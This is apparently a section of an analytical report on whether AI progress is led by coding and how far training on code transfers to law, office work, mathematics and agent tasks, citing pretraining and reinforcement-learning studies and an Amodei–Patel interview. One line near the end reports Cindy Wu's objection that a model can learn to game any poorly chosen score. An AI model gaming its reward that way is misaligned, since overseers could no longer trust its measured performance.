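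### Progress in everything at once

Models may be getting better at most tasks, with or without special training. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on more than 6,000 work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. If developers improved models for one job at a time, ability should jump in a few kinds of task and barely change in the others. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of such jumps. Ability mostly rose gradually across a wide range of tasks.

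This is good evidence against the strong claim that AI improves only where developers direct their effort, but it is less helpful for explaining why coding leads. The tasks were all text-based and chosen as suitable for language models, so they exclude much of the work where progress would be slowest. Buying training tasks for many occupations at once, as developers increasingly did, would also produce a broad rise.

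Robotics may be a clearer case of progress without direct effort. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks the model was never explicitly trained to do. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically for robots. If physical skills can improve without direct training, slow progress in self-driving may be partly due to the limits of the models companies had at the time.

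General progress could also come from skills that many fields share. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that agents can now make 3D scenes by writing programs for modelling software and game engines, which turns a design job into a coding job and makes parts of it easier to check. The paper argues that what matters is whether a task can supply this kind of feedback, which isn't unique to programming. Time spent training a model to code might then count as effort toward design too, so even perfect accounts of spending by field might not show how much effort went toward each one.

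### Experiments and disclosures that would separate the causes

AI developers could help most by publishing quarterly figures for what they spend on each field, including computing power, staff and training tasks, along with scores on tests that don't change. This would replace the invented 10 and 3 in the worked example with real numbers. To show why law got less, developers would also have to release what they expected before they started. If a memo showed that a developer rejected legal work because good graders cost too much, that would point to difficulty, whereas a lack of customers would point to revenue.

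Researchers could also test this by training two copies of one model, one on coding and one on legal work, with an equal budget for each. Suppose a coding task costs $20 to make and a legal task costs $4,000, and each uses $480 of computing power. A budget of $10 million would buy 20,000 coding tasks but only about 2,200 legal ones. If the legal copy improved much less, researchers should repeat the experiment with the same number of tasks for each copy. Equal improvement in the second trial would mean that law is harder mainly because its practice material is expensive. If the legal copy still improved less, something about the work itself would be harder to learn.

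The two copies would start with different advantages, because pretraining includes much more code than legal drafting. The comparison of common and rare programming languages avoided some of this problem by using the same exercises for both. For coding and law, researchers could start from several models trained on different amounts of legal text and see whether extra text reduced the number of practice tasks needed. They would also need a measure of improvement that is more comparable across the two fields than test scores, such as how much time the model saves an experienced lawyer or programmer.

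Business disruptions could provide cheaper evidence. Kourabi and Patel describe how several AI developers mostly stopped buying data from Scale AI, which had earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024, after Meta absorbed much of it. The developers didn't want Meta to see what they were asking for. This disruption had little to do with which work was hard. If Scale AI had supplied a developer with more material for medicine than for coding, that developer's next model should have improved less at medicine. Only the companies have the purchase records needed to check this, and new suppliers may have filled the gap too quickly for any effect to show.

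Choosing the work to train on at random would be better still. A research funder could list 40 kinds of neglected office work, pick 20 by lottery, and pay for the same amount of training in each, using an openly available model. Because the lottery would ignore how easy the work looked, any greater improvement in those 20 than in the other 20 would come from the training effort. Differences among the 20 would show how much difficulty matters when each kind of work gets the same budget.

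## Does training on code improve everything else?

Training on code improves some other skills and barely changes others. The more widely the improvement spreads, the less it matters that developers worked on coding first. If training on code also made models much better at law and accounting, automation of those jobs would never fall far behind automation of coding. If it helped with little besides programming and research, AI could do most AI research years before it could do most office work.

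### How transfer shortens a lead

The earlier comparison of coding and law left out transfer, which occurs when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. In that comparison, coding needed 100 units of training effort and got 10 a year, while law needed 150 and got 3. Now suppose that each unit of training in one field also counts as some fraction of a unit in the other.

| Share of effort that carries over | Coding automated after | Law automated after | Gap |
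|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 50 years | 40 years |
| 20% | 9.4 years | 30 years | 20.6 years |
| 50% | 8.7 years | 18.8 years | 10.1 years |
| All of it | 7.7 years | 11.5 years | 3.8 years |

If only a fifth of the effort carries over, the gap is about half as long as it would be with no transfer. With complete transfer, law takes longer only because it is harder.

AI can automate research early only if practice at coding also makes it better at the rest of research, such as choosing experiments, but helps much less with office work. If it helped with neither, companies would have AI that is excellent at research engineering but still needs people to direct it. The models in TasteVal got better at choosing experiments, perhaps without direct training, so some transfer from coding seems to happen.

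### Changing the share of code in pretraining

The most direct test is to pretrain the same model several times with different amounts of code. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the AI company Cohere did this in *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025). They trained six models with 470 million parameters (weights) on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100 per cent.

The model trained on a quarter code did best at reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4 per cent higher than a model trained on no code. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would become 51.7. A model trained only on code scored 18.3 per cent lower than the one trained on none. Factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4 per cent at a quarter code and 31 per cent at three-quarters, presumably because the code replaced text that contained facts.

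The order of training mattered more than the share of code. A model trained first on code and then, for the second half, mostly on text reasoned 8.8 per cent better than one trained on the same total amount of data, all of it text. The quality of the code also mattered. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of a code-only model's training data with carefully verified Python problems, its language reasoning improved by 9 per cent and its programming by 45 per cent.

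Aryabumi and colleagues call code a critical building block for abilities far beyond programming, but that wording is strong for gains below 10 per cent. The models that were best at language were far from the best at programming, and this trade-off grew when the team repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much larger, and nobody outside the companies that build them knows whether the trade-off kept growing.

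The effect of code also depends on the task. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that more code helped with arithmetic and with tasks with formally structured answers, but could harm performance on purely linguistic and factual tasks. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, compared training mixtures with 25, 35 and 45 per cent code. In their billion-parameter models, more code went with worse answers about everyday objects (a correlation of −0.77) and somewhat better answers about social situations (0.51). They suggest that the answers about objects got worse because code contains few descriptions of the physical world. But the share of ordinary web text fell from 65 to 25 per cent as the share of code rose, so the cause may have been the loss of that text rather than the added code.

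If these patterns hold in larger models, pretraining on code should help more with bookkeeping, which involves a lot of arithmetic and fixed formats, than with plumbing or teaching.

Evidence from fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model to imitate example answers, is weaker than it looks. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested 14 base models before and after fine-tuning on code, ordinary language, or an equal mixture of the two. Code or the mixture gave the best result on 64 per cent of language tasks. But two of the three kinds of fine-tuning included code, so they would give the best result about two-thirds of the time even if code made no difference, as long as the models without fine-tuning rarely came first.

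### Reinforcement learning on one subject

Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, where transfer matters more because every training task costs money. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved at other things. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

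| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

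Imitation lowered the model's scores on half of these tests, while reinforcement learning lowered none. The programming score rose by 11 points, although the model practised no programming. Scores on medical questions and following instructions barely changed. The large gain in planning is suspicious because two different kinds of training produced almost the same score. Both may simply have taught an untrained model to give its answers in the form the test required.

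Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested whether training on code, as well as on mathematics, improves performance in other subjects. They built Guru, a collection of problems in six subjects, and trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different subject. They needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, questions about tables, or predicting what a short program does without running it.

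Predicting a program's behaviour is part of a programmer's daily work, but models still needed separate practice at it, so a task's resemblance to coding doesn't guarantee that training on code will improve it. Questions about tables, the closest of the six subjects to bookkeeping, also needed their own practice. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference. The models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in any subject may have helped them use what they had partly learned about those three. If so, transfer adds to the advantage of fields with plenty of public data and helps less with work recorded mainly in private ledgers.

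Narrower training can even make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on only the harder mathematics problems, it scored 6.3 points higher on one mathematics contest but 9.2 points lower on a set of simple programming exercises than when they trained it on problems of every difficulty. Training on all six subjects together usually worked at least as well as training on the subject being tested. A developer that wants a model to do office work has to train it on office tasks, but can do so without making it much worse at other things.

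### Agents that work over many steps

Puzzles and exam questions are short, but agents have to keep track of a long job whatever its subject, so transfer may work differently for them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that large-scale reinforcement learning on coding agents also improved the model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Strong transfer would produce these gains, though the developer is describing its own model.

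*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measures a related skill, which is predicting how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions rather than carrying out tasks. Training the model only on terminal sessions, in which an agent types commands, raised its score on predicting those sessions from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for using outside tools. The paper concludes that the model learned how environments behave in general. But the gains in other fields appeared within ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training in making such predictions, so some of the gain across fields could come from learning what the task was.

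Other results are less encouraging. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes adding a stage of training on coding-agent tasks, after which scores for following instructions and for mathematics both changed by less than half a point. The stage used only about 4,000 tasks and ended while the model was still improving, so longer training might have done more. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) notes that agents trained to fix reported bugs don't reliably get better at writing tests or building software libraries. If practice at one kind of programming can fail to improve another, it may also fail to improve work unrelated to programming, such as tax advice.

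Where agent training does carry over, it may be because models learn working habits. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model's attempts at other coding benchmarks before and after training on 1,700 coding tasks. Before training, the model forgot requirements, tested too narrowly, broke things that used to work, and relied on weak evidence that its answer was right. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model implemented the whole request, based its tests on the requirements instead of its own code, and built something to check its work against when the task didn't provide it.

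An accountant doing the year-end books needs the same habits. An AI researcher does too, especially the last habit, since models lose much of their efficiency at research when nobody gives them a score. However, all the tests involved coding, and the comparison covered only tasks where the model had improved, so it can't show how often the habits failed to appear.

Training on office work also seems to improve coding. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes training a model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other office tools, none of them software engineering. The paper attributes the resulting improvement in software engineering to a shared need to manage long tasks whose state keeps changing. If so, coding isn't a uniquely good starting point. A company that had begun with office work would also have improved its programmers'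 tools, and coding's lead would be due more to easy testing and eager customers than to any special benefit for other skills.

### One general factor

Comparisons of finished models seem to support strong transfer. Epoch AI found that one general factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores, and that a smaller second factor distinguishes models that are strong at agent tasks. A factor is one number for each model, chosen to predict its scores on all the benchmarks as well as possible. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 in coding and 30, 50 and 70 in law, one number per model can predict both scores.

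Those scores wouldn't show that training on code had made the models better at law. The best model might simply be the largest, or its developer might have bought training tasks in both fields. To detect transfer, researchers need to hold a model's size and amount of training constant while changing what it trains on.

Fan and colleagues came close to this by comparing benchmark scores across nine mixtures of training data. In models with 240 million parameters, the mixtures that improved scores on one group of benchmarks often lowered scores on others. In models with a billion parameters, scores on related benchmarks rose together more often. Two skills can therefore improve together across generations because models are getting bigger, even if changing the data mixture to improve one skill in a small model makes the other worse. This trade-off may fade as models grow, but a billion parameters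 is too few to show what happens in the largest models.

The general factor, like the broad gains that Mertens and colleagues found, is evidence that more than coding has improved, but either transfer or training on a broad range of tasks could explain it. The second factor suggests that skill at agent tasks varies partly independently of general ability. That fits the idea that agent training mostly helps with other agent tasks, but developers that buy many coding environments probably buy other agent environments too, which could produce the same pattern.

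### Amodei and Patel on why models need so much practice

When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei in February 2026, the two drew different conclusions from companies' spending on training environments. Patel asked why companies were building environments to teach models to use Slack or Excel if the models could generalise. A person who has learned to use one office program doesn't need thousands of scored attempts to learn the next. Patel worried that models lack the basic human ability to learn and that developers are making up for it one skill at a time, a concern he partly attributed to the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

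Amodei answered with the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1, its first large language model, on a narrow collection of fiction, and the model did not generalise well to other text. For GPT-2 it collected pages from across the web, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly work out the pattern and continue it. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, starting with mathematics contests, then moving to code and many other tasks. On this view, developers build an Excel environment more to make the whole collection of environments broad enough for general skill to appear than to teach Excel.

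OpenAI could take broad text from the web, but someone has to build every training environment. Even if Amodei is right that breadth produces general skill, assembling that breadth could take years and a great deal of money. He could also be wrong about how much breadth is enough. Cheng and colleagues gave their six-subject models two tests outside those subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model did no better than some models trained on a narrower range. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 34 points on one test, compared with 29 and 28 for two models trained more narrowly, but only matched the better of them on the other. This is mild support for Amodei and suggests that larger models gain more from variety, but six subjects are far less varied than the web.

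Patel also took Amodei's emphasis on verifiable tasks as a sign of doubt about generalisation. Amodei said he already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. His one basic doubt was about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He feared that models might master everything checkable but only some of the rest.

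By November 2026 Patel had moved much closer to Amodei's dates, but not because of a new belief in transfer. Patel's main evidence was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and it later solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. It showed little ability to ask important new questions, but Patel argues that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mostly want whatever makes training work better.

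Patel still described GPT-6 later that month as a narrow intelligence that could solve such a problem but couldn't take over from a video editor. In this account, the research carries over to other fields even if the model's own skills don't. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also worked for text and images in general. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those methods now help in many fields. A model that was good only at AI research could therefore find training methods that would make its successors better at everything. Patel expects general ability to follow within about a year of such a model.

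Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a model can learn to game any poorly chosen score. Patel replied that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs. The main improvements to public datasets came from filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without knowing any other field.

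That reply is good for pretraining but weaker for the later stages, where developers have been paying lawyers to write legal tasks and grade the answers. An automated researcher might design a method that needs far fewer such tasks. If it doesn't, the gap between automated research and general ability could be much longer than the year Patel allows.

### Doing office work with code

Coding ability can also help a model do other jobs, even without improving its knowledge of them, because an agent can write programs that do the work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) contrasts a coding agent with a simple banking agent that has four ready-made tools for checking a balance and withdrawing, depositing and transferring money. A coding agent writes its own tools as it works. It can install software it lacks, read error messages and correct its scripts, so in theory it could work in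 any software environment.

Suppose a firm asks such an agent to match 12,000 invoices with bank payments. The agent writes a program that compares amounts, dates and names, and matches all but 300. It needs to know very little about accounting. If the accounting software lets other programs read its data, the agent also doesn't have to operate the software with a mouse, which agents have been much worse at than programming. Doing office tasks by writing programs would help the automation of routine office work follow soon after that of coding, even if training on code taught models nothing about accounting.

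The 300 remaining invoices still need judgement, and so does telling a van repair from a new asset. A program that applies the wrong rule will get it wrong every time. Ready-made tools have an advantage because a bank can build its rules into them, so that the transfer tool blocks prohibited payments. An agent that writes its own tools has to know those rules or find them out.

A program can cut an interview in seconds, but Patel's video editors also need to know what he and his audience like, which takes them months to learn. Amodei expected an AI agent to learn this by studying past edits, reading viewers' comments and asking the staff questions. He guessed that it would be one to three years before AI could match an editor with six months' experience.

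Patel suggested that AI had advanced so fast at coding because a codebase is a written memory of the job, which few other occupations have. Amodei agreed that a model can take in from the code what a new employee might need six months to learn. Employers in other fields could keep similar records. If a firm's bookkeeper noted the reason for every doubtful entry, an agent would have much of the context it now lacks, without anyone training a new model.
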